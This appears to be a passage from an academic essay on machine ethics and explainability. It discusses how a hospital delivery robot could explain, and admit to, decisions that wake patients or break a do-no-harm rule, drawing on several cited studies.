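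In their 2019 framework paper, Baum, Hermanns and Speith argue for combining machine ethics with explainability. They propose using formal arguments both to make decisions under ethical constraints and to explain those decisions to people. The explanation would then contain the arguments that produced the decision, and a person who rejects the decision could see which argument to dispute. Their proposal is a design, so it doesn't show that such explanations work in practice.

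Machine ethicists disagree about why their work is worth doing. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) discuss in turn each reason that van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticize. They do not all accept these reasons, but they agree that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value. Their agreement supports continuing the research more than selling the machines.

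The strongest part of the objection is about who takes responsibility, and designers can answer much of it through wording. The robot could say, "The hospital has told me to count each patient I wake as fifteen seconds. The ward route was faster even after I added that." This explanation states the value and shows that the hospital is the one to challenge about it, without the robot claiming to endorse it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent as accountable for something morally significant if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also has the right intentions. Under these definitions, the robot can report what it did as the source of the harm, while the people who set its values defend them.

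Explanations can also be used to challenge a robot's decisions rather than defend them. In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz (2026) proposes five grounds for contesting the morality of such systems, including explainability. A patient can't easily dispute the quarter-minute figure if nobody tells him about it.

### Explaining a wrong decision

Krarup and colleagues consider moral explanations especially important when a plan violates norms, but robots are least able to explain decisions that were simply wrong. The user study by Krarup and colleagues did not test whether a robot could explain its own wrong decision, because the robot in the study was judging what a man beside a railway could do.

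One cause is how researchers define an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues' definition covers alternatives that fail or are no better than the robot's plan, but not alternatives that are better. The shopping robot's designers likewise assumed that it had already chosen the best plan. A robot built on either assumption can defend its choice or say that an alternative is equally good, but it cannot admit that the listener's alternative was better.

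This cause is easier to confirm than the others because it appears in the definitions. Machine ethics has a related bias. Designers try to build machines that choose acceptable actions, so unacceptable ones appear mainly as options that the machine rejected. Tolmeijer and colleagues included only papers that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and excluded those focused on unethical behaviour, such as a program that lies. Their figure of nearly 35% is therefore weak evidence of how often machines explain their own wrongdoing.

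Research on ordinary robots covers failure, but usually only failure to complete the task. Marfil and colleagues describe a method by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro that explains a failed action by comparing it with the closest situation in which it would have succeeded. A robot that wakes four patients while delivering medicine has still completed its task, so its plan does not count as a failure. Designers could extend the method by also treating an impermissible plan as a failure and comparing it with the closest permissible one. The robot could then say, "I woke four patients. I could have avoided that by taking the corridor, which would have taken two minutes longer, and I should have."

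Sometimes no permissible plan exists. Designers could then adapt what planning researchers call an excuse, a change to the starting facts that would make an unsolvable problem solvable. Suppose a do-no-harm rule forbids waking patients, but a trolley blocks the corridor and the only other route is through a ward where patients are asleep. A nurse overrides the rule because the medicine is urgent. The program could look for the smallest change that would have allowed a permissible delivery, and report that the robot would not have had to go through the ward if the corridor had been clear. The hospital would then know what to fix, but this would be a poor answer to the patients unless the robot also said that it had woken them and who had overridden the rule.
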